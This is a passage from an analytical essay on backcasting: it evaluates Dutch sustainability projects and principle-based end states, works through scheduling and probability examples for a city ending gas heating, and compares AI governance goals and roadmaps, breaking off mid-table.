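That finding is awkward for anyone who values participation because it is democratic. Pesch and Quist replied that backcasters invite people with different views to expose weaknesses in a design, develop new ideas and help the results spread, and do not claim to represent the public. This is a fair defence of a research project, but it gives up much of the claim to legitimacy. A government that adopted the resulting plan would still need to seek public consent separately.

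It also leaves a problem that Pesch and Quist acknowledged: the people with enough influence to change a system usually depend on it most. They advise choosing participants carefully and balancing influence against creativity and commitment. Organisers can also look for people who can think beyond their employer's present interests. There is no formula for this, and however participants are chosen, they may grow closer to one another than to the organisations they came from.

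### Whether agreement blunts the goal

A group that needs everyone's support may settle for a goal that threatens nobody. In the protein project, the ministries had fixed the factor of 20 in advance, so participants could not negotiate it down, but they could still avoid uncomfortable ways of reaching it. Some participants wanted to discuss simply eating less meat, but the project's fixed objectives left no room for this, according to an earlier evaluation by Anne Loeber.

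The project's agenda had included regulation to shrink the meat industry, but none of the follow-up activities that Quist lists involved such regulation. They were mostly research, new products and public information. The Ministry of Agriculture, which had helped fund Profetas, later decided to leave meat substitutes to the market, partly because it considered the meat industry economically important.

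Profetas also dropped the 40% target. Quist saw such changes as useful because each new group could adapt the vision to its own interests while keeping the central idea that non-meat protein would become important in future diets. This flexibility probably helped attract researchers and companies. But the remaining idea has no date or quantity, so it would be hard to show that the vision had failed.

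The household project suggests that avoiding agreement has drawbacks too. Its participants kept three visions rather than compromise on one, but nobody took responsibility for any of them. Organisers could instead settle on one vision and keep its target and date fixed while letting participants argue over the means, though this would probably lose them some supporters.

### The missing comparison

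Nobody knows what would have happened in these fields without the backcasts. The research council already wanted to fund an environmental programme, and would presumably have chosen another topic if it had not chosen protein foods. Foreign food companies that had not attended the Dutch workshops were also buying meat-substitute brands. But Quist found no comparable academic programme abroad, which is some evidence that the backcast influenced Dutch research.

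Quist's choice of cases limits the evidence further. In a preliminary rating of the programme's first twelve projects, only four had more than modest follow-up, and several ratings were uncertain. Quist then picked two with the highest rating, along with a SusHouse project known to have had little effect. This is a sensible way to look for causes, but it can't show how often backcasting works. Quist had also been a junior member of the protein team and had run the household study. One of the thesis's supervisors, Philip Vergragt, had co-written the national programme's original proposal.

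Quist had answers to some of these doubts. He included an unsuccessful project, which gave the study at least one contrast, and asked interviewees about outside events that might explain the results. In the protein case, he judged that such events had a modest influence on average, though Profetas could not have taken the form it did without the research council's initiative. A controlled trial would also be hard to run, since no two regions or industries are alike and the effects take decades.

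Researchers could still make a weaker comparison, using any topics in the programme's 1992 proposal that it never pursued, or ordinary research projects that received about €2 million at the same time. If those had attracted as many partners and as much later funding, the money and contacts would explain the Dutch results better than working backward from 2035 would.

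## Choosing and specifying the end state

The Dutch research programme Profetas kept the protein project's hopes for non-meat protein but dropped its target of 40% by 2035. Without a number and a date, planners cannot work backward to a growth rate or a milestone.

Planners who specify an end state have to decide how much of it to describe. They can describe it in full, as the Swedish energy study Solar Sweden did when it calculated how much land its plantations would need, or list a few conditions that any acceptable future would meet. They also need to know whether they are describing a final destination or a safe stopping point, where people could take stock before going further. Setting a date lets them calculate how fast things must change, though the date may be arbitrary. It matters who chooses the end state, since a ministry, a company and a group of residents will want different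 things. There also has to be a way to tell when the end state has been reached.

### Principles instead of pictures

Holmberg and Robèrt (2000), in *Backcasting – a framework for strategic planning*, proposed backcasting from principles that any sustainable society would have to respect. They developed the idea with The Natural Step, a Swedish organisation that advises companies. The Natural Step compares backcasting from a detailed scenario to assembling a jigsaw puzzle from a shared picture, and backcasting from principles to playing chess. A vast number of positions are checkmate, so a chess player can't know in advance which one will end the game, but knows what they have in common and can play towards one. The organisation prefers principles because large groups almost never agree on a detailed future, and because a detailed picture may keep them from thinking of something better.

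Robèrt, Broman and Basile (2013), in *Analyzing the Concept of Planetary Boundaries from a Strategic Sustainability Perspective*, explain where the principles came from. The method's developers asked which basic mechanisms lead human activity to damage nature and society, then put a "not" in front of each. In a sustainable society, on their account:

- substances from the Earth's crust, such as fossil carbon and metals, do not steadily build up in nature;
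- substances that society makes, such as the refrigerants called CFCs, do not steadily build up in nature;
- people do not steadily degrade nature by physical means, such as overfishing;
- people do not live under conditions that steadily undermine their ability to meet their needs.

Each principle must be necessary, so that planners don't rule out acceptable futures, and together the principles must be sufficient to cover the whole goal. They should be general enough to make sense to everyone involved, concrete enough to guide decisions, and distinct enough to monitor separately. Robèrt and colleagues think many plans fail these tests, either because they rely on a detailed, static scenario in a quickly changing world or because they offer only a slogan. Their example of a slogan is the best-known definition of sustainable development, which is to meet people's needs now without preventing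 future generations from meeting theirs.

Principles helped the appliance maker Electrolux decide how to replace CFCs, coolants that destroy the ozone layer. When manufacturers had to stop using CFCs, the standard replacement was HCFCs, a related group of chemicals that do less damage. But HCFCs also break down slowly, so they too would build up in nature, and a company that adopted them would later have had to pay to switch again, to hydrocarbons. Electrolux needed no detailed calculations to decide to move away from all persistent coolants. This account comes from the method's developers, but the reasoning doesn't depend on their word.

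Holmberg and Robèrt also wanted early investments to be flexible enough for later ones to build on, and to pay for themselves fairly quickly. HCFCs would have failed the flexibility test, and a company that ignores the payback test may run out of money halfway.

The method's weakness is that nobody can tell from the principles alone how much is too much. Robèrt and colleagues concede this, but reply that people can know overeating causes obesity without measuring exactly when they eat more than they burn. That is fair about direction, but the principles contain no quantities or dates, so a company could be moving the right way far too slowly without being able to tell, a problem Robinson's procedure would reveal immediately.

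In *Scientific consensus on sustainability*, Upham (2000) also doubted that everyone could agree on the principles. Many people reject the principles' implication that the physical economy, apart from biodegradable material, must stop growing. Upham argued that anyone who makes sustainability practical has to choose which features of the world to sustain, and that they cannot derive this choice from science.

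The same method would produce principles for AI. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025), a research agenda from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), lists four kinds of catastrophe: humanity loses control of AI, someone misuses it to cause mass harm, great powers go to war over it, or a harmful regime or set of values becomes permanent. People with very different hopes could accept a future defined by the absence of all four.

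An end state for AI defined by principles would not be very concrete, though. A refrigerator company can test whether a coolant breaks down, but nobody has a reliable test for whether an AI system would seize power if it had the chance. A factory can pollute for years and then stop, whereas humanity might not recover from losing control of AI even once. AI planners therefore need to know beforehand whether a step is safe, which is what the principles would help them with least.

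### Stopping points before the destination

In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord describes a stopping point called existential security, "a place where existential risk is low and stays low". Ord defines an existential risk as one that threatens to destroy humanity's long-term potential, through extinction or through a collapse or dystopia from which people could never recover. *What is existential security*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, collects Ord's statements on the idea and works through the arithmetic.

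If the risk remained at 1% per century, humanity would last 100 centuries on average. If each century's risk were instead a tenth lower than the previous one's, the chance of never suffering a catastrophe would be

(1 − 0.01) × (1 − 0.009) × (1 − 0.0081) × … ≈ 90.5%.

The post adds that a constant risk would also suffice if it were tiny. A risk of 1 in 100 trillion per year would add up to about 1% over a trillion years.

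Ord leaves open exactly which institutions would keep the risk low, and nobody could measure whether humanity had reached this end state. A century without a catastrophe has a 99% chance of happening if the risk is 1%, and a 90% chance if the risk is 10%, so surviving one is weak evidence that the risk was the lower of the two. Ord's account suggests a partial solution, since it only requires society to be on a course where it takes new dangers seriously from the start, even if it can't foresee them all. Observers can see whether governments have institutions that do this, though they would still have to guess how much those institutions lower the risk.

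Ord wants humanity, once it is secure, to spend a long time working out what is valuable before making irreversible choices, such as settling the galaxy. He has suggested that this "long reflection" might take centuries or more, and the philosopher William MacAskill has suggested perhaps a million years.

Hanson (2021), in *‘Long reflection’ is crazy bad idea*, objected that ordinary small changes add up to irreversible ones within decades, and that preventing this for centuries would take something like a world government. He added that people would grow used to a static society, and that if ending it required broad agreement, a small group could keep it going forever. A commenter on *Robin Hanson on the Long Reflection*, a post excerpting his argument, replied that most of human history had been very static anyway.

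Ord gave a better answer in the comments on *The Long (Self-)Correction*, a 2026 essay by Wei Dai, who writes about philosophy and AI. Ord wrote that the proposal was only ever to delay radical steps, such as building superintelligence, until people could judge the risk, not to ban all change. This answers the complaint about small changes. But every country would still have to refrain from building superintelligence for a very long time, and somebody would have to enforce that. Ord also prefers not to give the reflection a formal structure, so nobody would have the authority to declare it finished.

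Dai doubts that security can come first. Dai thinks people are bad at philosophy and long-term strategy and don't realise it, so they could easily commit permanently to a wrong course. On this view, humanity will be secure only once it has largely corrected these flaws. Ord would deal with the immediate dangers first and reflect afterward. Planning backward from Ord's end state would therefore put the milestones in the opposite order from planning backward from Dai's, although Ord and Dai agree on most of what has to happen.

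MacAskill's own proposal is more general. His *Viatopia* (2026), written for the research organisation Forethought, defines viatopia as "an intermediate state of society that is on track for a near-best future". He compares it to a good education, which helps a teenager who has no idea what to do in life. His provisional list of conditions includes material abundance, scientific knowledge, the ability to avoid wars, very little catastrophic risk, and public debate in which better arguments tend to win. The long reflection would be one form of viatopia, and he leaves the final destination open.

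This may be too accommodating to guide a plan. MacAskill rejects solving urgent problems one at a time because that approach can't settle whether to speed AI up to cure disease sooner or slow it down to gain wisdom and security. But his list doesn't settle this either, because abundance is a reason to go faster, low risk is a reason to go slower, and the list doesn't assign them weights. MacAskill can reply that the list is only an illustration, and that a "sufficiently-specified" version should guide decisions. Until someone supplies that version, planners can't work backward very far from the list.

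Planners could also easily miss a disagreement about whether to build superintelligence first. Ord has said that the long reflection would take place before superintelligence, while Dai reads viatopia as a society that already has it. Two groups could spend years preparing for what seemed to be the same future before discovering this difference.

### End states for AI itself

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith set a narrower target in a 2024 essay, *What is it to solve the alignment problem?* Carlsmith considers the problem solved if people have avoided a bad form of AI takeover, built the dangerous kind of superintelligent agents, gained access to the main benefits of superintelligence, and become able to get a significant share of those benefits from such agents. A government that never builds these agents may avoid the problem but hasn't solved it. A company that builds them but can't use them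 safely hasn't solved it either. The definition leaves open whether takeover is avoided because the agents never attempt it or because they try and fail.

A dictator with an obedient superintelligence could meet all of these conditions. Carlsmith's definition allows this because it covers only one problem that people must deal with on the way to a good society if they build such agents. Anyone who uses it in a backcast needs to add conditions about who holds power.

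*Engineering the future*, a chapter of the physicist Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human*, describes a world that gets most of the benefits of AI without anyone building systems that are highly autonomous, general and capable all at once. Companies would build "tool AI" instead, and people would make the important decisions. Developers of any system that acted by itself would have to guarantee its limits, state the probability of failure and justify that figure. Aguirre leaves open whether people should build superintelligence later, once they can do it safely.

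Aguirre admits that cures for many diseases would take longer, which is a strong objection for anyone who is ill now. The reply is that almost everyone would still benefit after a wait, while a rushed attempt could kill everyone. The strength of this reply depends on how long the delay is and how much it reduces the risk of extinction. About 60 million people die each year, so even if superintelligence could prevent every death, a ten-year delay would lose about 600 million lives, or 7% of the world's population. Counting only people alive today, the expected number of lives saved would exceed the number lost if the delay cut the chance of extinction by more than about 7 percentage points. A fifty-year delay would need a far larger reduction.

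Barnett and Scher favour a worldwide halt to developing and deploying the most advanced AI. It would last until researchers had "justified confidence that progress can resume without catastrophic risk", which could take decades. They don't specify what researchers would have to discover, and they list "not a complete strategy" among the halt's drawbacks.

Dai asks of any pause, "until when, and for what purpose?" One reader answered that people disagree about the eventual solution, but nearly all the proposed solutions need time, so a pause can deliberately leave the choice open. Dai accepted much of this. The argument is a good defence of a pause, but it also makes the pause a milestone on the way to several possible futures. If people never became confident in a solution, the pause would become permanent without anyone having chosen that.

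Few of these proposals have a clear finishing line.

| End state | What would bring it to a close | What people could observe |
|---|---|---|
| Existential security | Nothing, since it has to last | Institutions that respond early to new dangers |
| Long reflection | Enough confidence about what is valuable | Changes in moral opinion |
| Viatopia | A choice of which future to pursue | Abundance, peace and open debate |
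| Solved alignment | Nothing, though stronger AI might reopen the problem | Useful work from agents that could be dangerous |
| Tool AI | A guarantee that stronger AI is safe | No forbidden systems, and published failure rates |
| Halt | Justified confidence in safety | No training of more advanced systems |

None of them has a date either. That is sensible when nobody knows how long the research will take, but it means a planner can't tell from any of them alone whether the world is already behind schedule.

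### Do different goals share first steps?

People who propose stopping points often assume that they can postpone their disagreements. The philosopher John Rawls proposed that some goods are useful to people whatever else they want, and MacAskill suggests that the same is true of societies. Barnett and Scher say it "should be uncontroversial" that humanity should be able to stop AI development if it decides to. They call the means of doing so an Off Switch, and argue that it would also help governments deal with terrorism and other threats.

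We can test the claim on two groups who both fear superintelligence in the next few years but want different futures. One wants a planned slowdown that ends in superintelligence, like the one in *AI 2040*, where the handover happens in 2040. The other wants a shutdown with no end date.

| Early step | Planned slowdown | Indefinite shutdown |
|---|---|---|
| Record who owns advanced chips and inspect data centres | Yes | Yes |
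| Protect existing AI models from theft | Yes | Yes |
| Agree on what to do in an AI emergency | Yes | Yes |
| Publish AI research | Yes, so that no country gains a secret lead | No, if it could help someone build a dangerous system |
| Make more advanced chips | Yes, under inspection | No |
| Train stronger models | Yes, slowly | No |

The claim holds for the first three rows. To get what they want, both groups need governments to be able to check on one another. Verification is hard to build, so the two groups could work on it together for years. Verification also meets Holmberg and Robèrt's test of flexibility, because inspectors who can enforce a limit on training can also enforce a ban.

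But the groups need different standards of verification. If a government hid 100,000 advanced chips during a slowdown, the official projects might have a hundred times as many and better models, so the secret project would probably stay behind. In a shutdown, the secret project would have no competition, and with enough time it might reach superintelligence first. A verification system that satisfied supporters of the slowdown could therefore seem dangerously weak to supporters of the shutdown, who would need it to detect much smaller sites.

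Negotiators must also decide at the outset whether to allow stronger models later, because an agreement that limits training has to set a limit and that limit may or may not be allowed to rise. The two groups could begin with a fixed limit and a date for reviewing it, but they would prepare for opposite decisions at the review. Supporters of the slowdown would want better models for alignment research, partly because the treaty might collapse before 2040, while supporters of the shutdown would see each new model as a step towards the disaster they want to prevent.

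The decision about whether to publish research is harder to put off because nobody can withdraw an algorithm once it is public. If the agreement requires openness from the start and a later discovery makes it possible to train dangerous AI on ordinary hardware, inspecting large data centres will no longer be enough to enforce a shutdown. The group that wants a shutdown should insist on settling the publication rules before it signs, even though they seem minor compared with the future of superintelligence.

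The two groups' agreement rests on a shared fear and doesn't extend to people without it. A company director who thinks superintelligence will be safe and wants it soon has little reason to pay for inspections, and someone who mainly fears an oppressive world government may regard the Off Switch itself as the threat.

### Fixing too much or too little

That last worry applies to any end state meant to endure. Whoever specifies it may make one group's values permanent, and MacAskill points out that many of the utopias imagined since Plato look more like dystopias today. Barnett and Scher rate the risk of a bad lock-in as high if the United States races to gain control of AI worldwide, and as medium even under the halt they favour. Under a halt, the monitoring that stops a rogue AI project could also help a government watch its opponents.

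A reader of *The Long (Self-)Correction* suggested allowing only future changes compatible with humanity's 2026 values, to prevent a destructive ideology from taking over. The reader then noticed that earlier civilisations could have used this rule to keep wives obedient to their husbands.

Keeping options open is an obvious precaution, and MacAskill includes it among the conditions for viatopia. But it still favours some values over others, as Upham's argument about sustainability suggests. A believer who thinks that God has already revealed how people should live may see no point in debating the question for a thousand years. If the debate ends in the believer's favour, though, people can still act on that conclusion, whereas making the believer's values permanent at the start would leave those who disagree no chance to have theirs adopted.

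Planners can avoid imposing anything by making the goal vague, but then it may not constrain them at all. Robinson (2004), in *Squaring the circle*, thought that "sustainable development" might still benefit from "constructive ambiguity" like that of diplomats, who often leave important terms undefined. A precise definition would have driven away everyone whose views it left out, and better definitions might emerge as people tried to put the idea into practice.

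Ambiguity can help to build a coalition, as it seems to have done for Profetas. It is less useful for finding a pathway, because planners work backward by ruling out options. They can check whether an end state is specific enough by naming a decision it would rule out. A halt rules out the next large training run. Viatopia rules out giving one government permanent control of the world, but leaves the pace of AI development mostly open. "AI that benefits everyone" rules out almost nothing, and the head of an AI company and a campaigner for a shutdown could both endorse it without changing their plans.

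A goal can safely stay vague only until the first irreversible step. Two governments could leave "safe superintelligence" undefined while they recorded chips and trained inspectors, but they would need to agree on a definition before either started building it.

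## What a backcast can and cannot show

Planners who have agreed on an end state and worked backward from it will eventually have a pathway to show people. Readers may take it as evidence for four different claims:

1. The end state is possible.
2. Taking these steps would be enough to reach it.
3. A particular step is necessary, so nobody could reach the end state without it.
4. The end state is likely.

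A single pathway can show at most that the end state is possible and that these steps would be enough to reach it. Other pathways may avoid some of the steps, and the end state may never come about.

Even the claims a pathway can support hold only under three conditions. First, the steps have to be possible together as well as separately. A country may have enough land to grow fuel for its lorries or for its power stations, but not for both. Second, the factors the plan takes as given have to turn out roughly as assumed. Third, somebody has to take the steps. Damsø and colleagues acknowledged that the Danish region of Zealand had no significant authority over energy planning. Municipalities, utilities and state agencies would therefore have had to carry out the plan for its renewable supply.

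### Why necessity is harder to show

Robinson wrote in 1990 that analysts work backward to determine whether a future is physically feasible and "what policy measures would be required to reach that point". "Required" is too strong if they have found only one pathway. They may know that those measures would work, but the measures are required only if every possible pathway depends on them, including those nobody has worked out.

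Mander and colleagues developed British decarbonisation scenarios that all met the same carbon target, with energy use ranging from about half the country's level to nearly double it. An analyst who had drawn up only the lowest-energy scenario might well have wrongly concluded that Britain had to use less energy to meet the target.

Höjer and Mattsson (2000), in *Determinism and backcasting in future studies*, criticised a similar habit in transport research. Some researchers believed that dense cities use less petrol because they are dense, which suggests that a sprawling city must become denser to cut its petrol use. Höjer and Mattsson thought such rules oversimplify the underlying mechanisms and can make planners overlook other ways to break a trend. For instance, the sprawling city could keep its layout and replace petrol cars with electric ones.

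Analysts can still show that a measure is necessary if they can put a limit on all the alternatives at once. Damsø and colleagues came close to doing so for Zealand, where the local renewable resources they could quantify fell 58 petajoules short of the demand projected for 2050 without energy savings. But they could not estimate how much geothermal and ambient heat the region could use, so savings were necessary only if those sources could not fill the gap. The conclusion also depends on the researchers' goal that the region supply its own energy. They ruled out imported biomass because growing it might damage land elsewhere. If it imported energy, the region might manage without the savings.

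### Finding options and testing them

In *Essence of Backcasting* (1996), Karl Dreborg placed backcasting in what philosophers of science call the context of discovery, where scientists think of hypotheses, rather than the context of justification, where they test them. On this view, a backcast succeeds if it gives people new and productive ideas about what they could do, and they need other methods to find out whether the ideas are right.

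Dreborg's view slightly understates what a backcast containing numbers can show. If a country's leaders believe that it cannot function without fossil fuels, a plan in which renewable supply meets demand is evidence that they are wrong. Kishita and colleagues also recommend concentrating on the path when the purpose is to test whether an existing vision is feasible. Dreborg's view fits better with the other two claims, that a step is necessary and that a goal is likely. A backcast may suggest either, but planners have to establish both in some other way.

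Höjer and Mattsson argued that backcasters also need forecasts before they begin, to check whether present trends lead to an unfavourable state. If a city wants 20% less traffic and a forecast shows that home working will cut it by 25%, the city has no reason to rebuild its suburbs to meet that target.

The forecast has to be good, though, and Höjer and Mattsson distrusted several rules that transport forecasters used. One was that people spend a roughly constant amount of time travelling each day, which implies that faster roads lead people to travel farther. If the rule is wrong, the city might plan an upheaval it doesn't need, or fail to act when it should. Even an accurate forecast that present trends will miss the target only gives planners a reason to look for another path. To judge whether that path is likely to succeed, they need to estimate how likely each step is.

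### A graph of milestones

In an invented city, most homes have gas heating, and the council wants to end this by the end of 2040. It could build a heat network, which would need pipes and a source of heat, such as waste heat from local factories. Or it could fit heat pumps in every home, which would need a stronger electricity grid and enough trained installers. Either way, parliament must pass a law that lets the city close its gas network.

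```
Heat source ----+
                +-- and --+
Pipes ----------+         |
                          +-- or --+
Stronger grid --+         |        |
                +-- and --+        +-- and --> No gas heating
Installers -----+                  |
                                   |
Closure law -----------------------+
```

Engineers use similar diagrams, called fault trees, to work back from an accident to the combinations of failures that could cause it. Kishita and colleagues list fault tree analysis among the methods that researchers have combined with backcasting.

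A set of milestones is sufficient if reaching all of them would bring about the end state. The law, the heat source and the pipes form one sufficient set, and the law, the grid and the installers form another. A milestone is necessary if no route remains when planners cross it out. The city could still use heat pumps without the pipes, but every route needs the law, so the law is the only necessary milestone on the graph.

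The graph may be incomplete, however. If heat pumps became so cheap that every household gave up gas by choice, the city could succeed without the law. Anyone who calls the law necessary assumes no such route exists.

Suppose each milestone has a 70% chance of being met in time, independently of the others. If the city plans only the heat network, it needs three milestones, so its chance of success is 0.7³, or 34.3%. If it can also use heat pumps, each option needs the law plus two milestones of its own. Each pair has a 49% chance, so the chance that at least one pair succeeds is 1 − 0.51², or 74%. Multiplying by 0.7 for the law gives an overall chance of 51.8%.

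In practice, the milestones would probably depend on some of the same things, such as whether national politicians keep supporting the change. Suppose the decade is equally likely to be good or bad for such policies. Each milestone has a 90% chance of being met in a good decade and a 50% chance in a bad one, so the average is still 70%. With both routes, the city's chance is 86.8% in a good decade and 21.9% in a bad one, which averages 54.3%.

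| | Heat network only | Both routes |
|---|---|---|
| Independent milestones | 34.3% | 51.8% |
| Good or bad decade | 42.7% | 54.3% |
| All succeed or all fail | 70% | 70% |

Correlation helps a plan that needs several things to go right, because successes tend to come together. It also makes a backup less useful, because the backup tends to fail when the main route does. A second route adds 17.5 percentage points if the milestones are independent but only 11.6 in the middle row, and it adds nothing if everything succeeds or fails together. A backup is therefore more useful if it depends on different people and different chance events from the main route.

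These figures are also minimums for the chance of reaching the end state, since the city might get there by a route nobody has drawn. A doubtful pathway therefore doesn't prove that the goal is unlikely. But a detailed pathway may be less likely than it looks, because extra detail can make a plan more convincing while each added step lowers the chance that all of them succeed. Ten independent steps with a 90% chance each have only about a 35% chance of all succeeding.

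### Working back from the date

The graph doesn't contain any dates, so the city could have a sufficient set of milestones and still run out of time. Project managers check for this with the critical path method, which the US Government Accountability Office explains in its scheduling guidance, *Early and Late Dates*. Planners first make a "forward pass", adding up durations from the first day to find the earliest time each task can start. They then make a "backward pass", subtracting durations from the finishing date to find the latest time each task can start. The difference between these two times is the task's slack, or float.

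When several tasks depend on the same earlier task, the dependent task that must start soonest sets the earlier one's deadline. In a house-building example from GAO's *Appendix IV*, workers must install the gas meter before they test either the plumbing or the furnace. The plumbing test must start by 28 January and the furnace test by 29 January, so the meter must be in place by the end of 27 January.

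The same calculation for the city's heat network starts on 1 January 2027 and has a target date of 1 January 2041. All dates in the table refer to 1 January.

| Task | Years | Must follow | Earliest start | Latest start | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secure a heat source | 3 | Nothing | 2027 | 2026 | −1 |
| Design the network and borrow money | 2 | Heat source | 2030 | 2029 | −1 |
| Lay the pipes | 7 | Design and loan | 2032 | 2031 | −1 |
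| Pass the closure law | 2 | Nothing | 2027 | 2036 | +9 |
| Connect homes and shut off the gas | 3 | Pipes and law | 2039 | 2038 | −1 |

Connecting the homes takes three years, so it must start by 2038. Laying the pipes takes seven, so it must start by 2031. Design and borrowing take two years, so they must start by 2029. Finding a heat source takes three, so it must start by 2026, a year before the plan begins. Slack of −1 means the city is already a year late. If every task goes as expected, the city will finish at the start of 2042.

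Negative slack means that the city cannot keep its date, its estimates and its order of work all at once, but it doesn't make the end state impossible. GAO's *Reasonableness of Float* explains that negative slack comes from fixing a date. GAO advises managers to ask whether the date is justified and to look for ways to recover the lost time. If they find none, they should admit that the milestone will be late.

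Managers can recover time by adding workers and money or by letting tasks overlap, but GAO's *Strategies for Recovery and Acceleration* points out that this helps only if it shortens the longest chain of tasks. Passing the closure law sooner would therefore not help here. A second crew could perhaps lay the pipes in six years, though GAO warns that less experienced workers may do poorer work. The city would do better to start connecting homes in finished districts two years before the last pipe is laid. It would then finish at the start of 2040, with a year to spare.

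That solution also exposes a mistake in the first plan, which made every household wait for the last pipe. According to GAO's *Common Barriers to Valid Float*, large negative slack most likely means that planners have left out a link between tasks or put them in an unrealistic order. A missing link can also produce large positive slack. The law appears to have nine years of slack, but a bank may refuse to lend until the law guarantees that households will switch. In that case, Parliament must pass the law before the city borrows, and the law's slack falls to two years even in the improved plan.

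The table treats every duration as certain. Once the bank has set its condition, a delay in either the law or the heat source will delay borrowing. GAO's *Merge Bias and Schedule Underestimation* calculates that if two such tasks are independent and each has a 60% chance of finishing on time, the chance that both do is 36%. With three tasks, it is 22%. GAO's real example is a US Coast Guard ship whose delivery milestone had 57 tasks or chains of tasks leading into it and was already five days behind. A review had identified only one risk. Even if each of the 57 had an independent 99% chance of being on time, the milestone would have had only a 56% chance.

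GAO recommends simulating a schedule many times with different durations, ideally based on how long similar work has taken, and counting how often it finishes in time. GAO's *Conducting a Schedule Risk Analysis* advises against looking only at the chain of tasks that seems longest today, because the longest chain can change from one run to the next.

### Redrawing the plan

Planners should repeat both calculations whenever a milestone is met or missed. Kishita and colleagues mention studies that combine backcasting with adaptive management, in which managers change their plans as they learn from results. A missed date is not always serious. Some tasks in a complex schedule can have negative slack without delaying the finish, according to Oracle's *Negative Float*, a help page for scheduling software.

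Meeting or missing one milestone can also be evidence about the others. In the example with good and bad decades, the city's chance of success rises from 54% to 78% if parliament passes the closure law. If the milestones were independent, it would rise from 52% to 74%. The rise is larger in the first case because the law's passage is evidence of a good decade. If the heat source falls through instead, the city loses one route and has reason to suspect a bad decade, so its chance falls to 23%, compared with 34% if the milestones were independent.

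These figures assume that the city can switch to heat pumps in time. Suppose strengthening the grid takes six years, while installers train, and fitting the pumps takes another five. The city must then start on the grid by 2030, when it expects to have secured its heat source. If the negotiations run a year over, the improved heat network plan can still meet the target, but the city will learn whether it needs heat pumps as a backup a year after the last date for starting on them. To keep the backup available, it would have to begin strengthening the grid in 2030 and risk wasting the money.

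Spare resources make such surprises easier to handle. The Zealand design has a surplus, so if something went wrong, the region could accept a less efficient but more flexible arrangement, such as heating more homes individually.

### When to drop the goal

A missed milestone is a reason to abandon a route, but it is a reason to abandon the goal only if the goal can't be reached without that milestone. If parliament permanently rejects the closure law and nobody can find a way around it, the city should give up the goal. If every known route would still miss the deadline after planners have tried to recover the time, the city has to change the date, perhaps to 2043.

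Some planners cannot choose a later date. The AI Futures Project believes superintelligence will arrive in 2030 unless it is delayed. If so, even a well-designed agreement to delay it would be too late in 2032.

A low chance of success isn't enough to justify dropping a goal, because the decision also depends on the alternatives. Suppose the city values ending gas heating at 100 points and halving it at 50, and has a 90% chance of halving it if it switches to that plan. Switching is then worth 45 points on average. If a failed attempt at the full goal would be worth nothing, the city should continue while its chance of success is above 45%. It should therefore continue at 54% and switch if the heat source falls through and its chance drops to 23%. But if a failed attempt would still convert enough homes to be worth 30 points, continuing at 23% would be worth about 46 points, slightly more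 than switching.

People may also find that they no longer want the end state, or that present trends will now reach it without a plan. Planners should write down at the start which events would make them stop, because once they have worked toward a goal for years, they may be tempted to shorten an estimate or invent another route whenever the plan fails. For example, the city's council could decide in 2027 that it will switch to halving gas use if by 2030 it has neither a heat source nor the money to strengthen the grid.

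## AI roadmaps that reason backward from a goal

On 12 June 2024, twelve people met at the Washington office of RAND, an American research organisation, to imagine that AI had made the world of 2045 a good place to live and to explain how that had happened. RAND organised the workshop with the Long Run Institute, whose staff supplied historical research. Lempert, Welburn and colleagues (2025), in *Applying History to Inform Anticipatory AI Governance*, present the workshop as a pilot for a method that combines backcasting with history. Other planners have written roadmaps that start from a goal for AI and propose treaties, laws and limits on computing to reach it.

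### A workshop about 2045

The participants included business leaders, financiers, technologists, government staff and two former members of Congress, one from each party. Most already had some connection to RAND or the institute. RAND had once run a backcast with people who were all committed to ending road deaths. This group had no shared picture of a good future with AI and no time to develop one, so the organisers supplied two.

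"Rising Choir" is adapted from a winning entry in a competition for people early in their AI careers. In it, billions of people take part in government through an open-source AI tool that collects their opinions and proposes compromises. Robots do more than 95% of daily tasks, and the world economy has grown twentyfold. RAND staff wrote "The Singularis", in which people with AI enhancements live peacefully alongside people without them and everyone works ten hours a week.

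The participants split into two groups, one for each scenario. The organisers asked them to imagine they had written a bestseller in 2045 about how their scenario came about, including what people did between 2025 and 2030 and which surprises helped or hindered them. After an hour, a journalist who covers AI interviewed a representative of each group as if the book had just come out. Over lunch, the institute's staff presented three case studies on machines that displaced workers, the booms and busts that followed inventions such as electricity, and American monopolies around 1900. The groups then revised their pathways.

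In the morning, both groups spent much of their time disputing the scenarios. The Rising Choir group doubted that one global tool could overcome national differences over data and free speech, or that AI would raise productivity twentyfold between 2025 and 2045, which would take growth of about 16% a year. The Singularis group did sketch a pathway, in which patients ask for AI enhancements to treat chronic illness, regulators approve them, and the treatments eventually give people abilities that no healthy person has.

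The Rising Choir group discussed how people might rework twentieth-century institutions. They imagined a political or economic shock that turned people towards decentralised government, and noted that this could also end badly. The Singularis group discussed regulation and investment, and argued that governments lack the expertise to regulate AI flexibly.

Lempert and colleagues concluded that the history had helped broaden the discussion, but they did not formally evaluate its effect. The groups had already spent an hour on their scenarios and heard each other's reports, so the second session might have been broader anyway. Participants had also received 30 pages of case studies before the workshop, so they had some of the history even in the morning session. Lempert and colleagues suggest surveying participants before and after, and comparing workshops with and without the case studies.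 They would also invite a wider range of people and let participants write their own scenarios.

The policy ideas from the day included new approaches to monopoly and more international cooperation. Someone who had never read either scenario could have proposed them. Lempert and colleagues see some value in this, because people who disagree about the ideal future can still look for policies compatible with many futures, but such policies may do nothing to bring any of those futures about.

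The organisers had also left out the hardest part of the route by asking participants to set aside catastrophic risks. Rising Choir states that regulation and technical limits have kept AI from becoming generally as capable as people. Neither group had to explain how governments had managed that, which is the main subject of the written roadmaps.

### Five written roadmaps

*A Narrow Path* (2024), by Andrea Miotti of the campaign group ControlAI and three co-authors, divides the work into three phases, called Safety, Stability and Flourishing. Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2025) sets out its policy proposals in the chapter *How to not build AGI*. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI that is at once highly autonomous, general and capable.) MIRI has produced two more roadmaps, the research agenda by Barnett and Scher and the draft treaty in *An International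 Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). The most recent roadmap is *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), by Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models.

| Roadmap | End state | Milestones, in order | Who must act first |
|---|---|---|---|
| *A Narrow Path* | Transformative AI under human control | Laws that prevent superintelligence for 20 years; a stable international system; a science of safe AI | National governments |
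| Keep the Future Human | Powerful AI tools, but no AGI until people can control it | The US and China each decide against superintelligence; they agree on verification and limits; licensing gradually replaces liability as the main control | The US and China |
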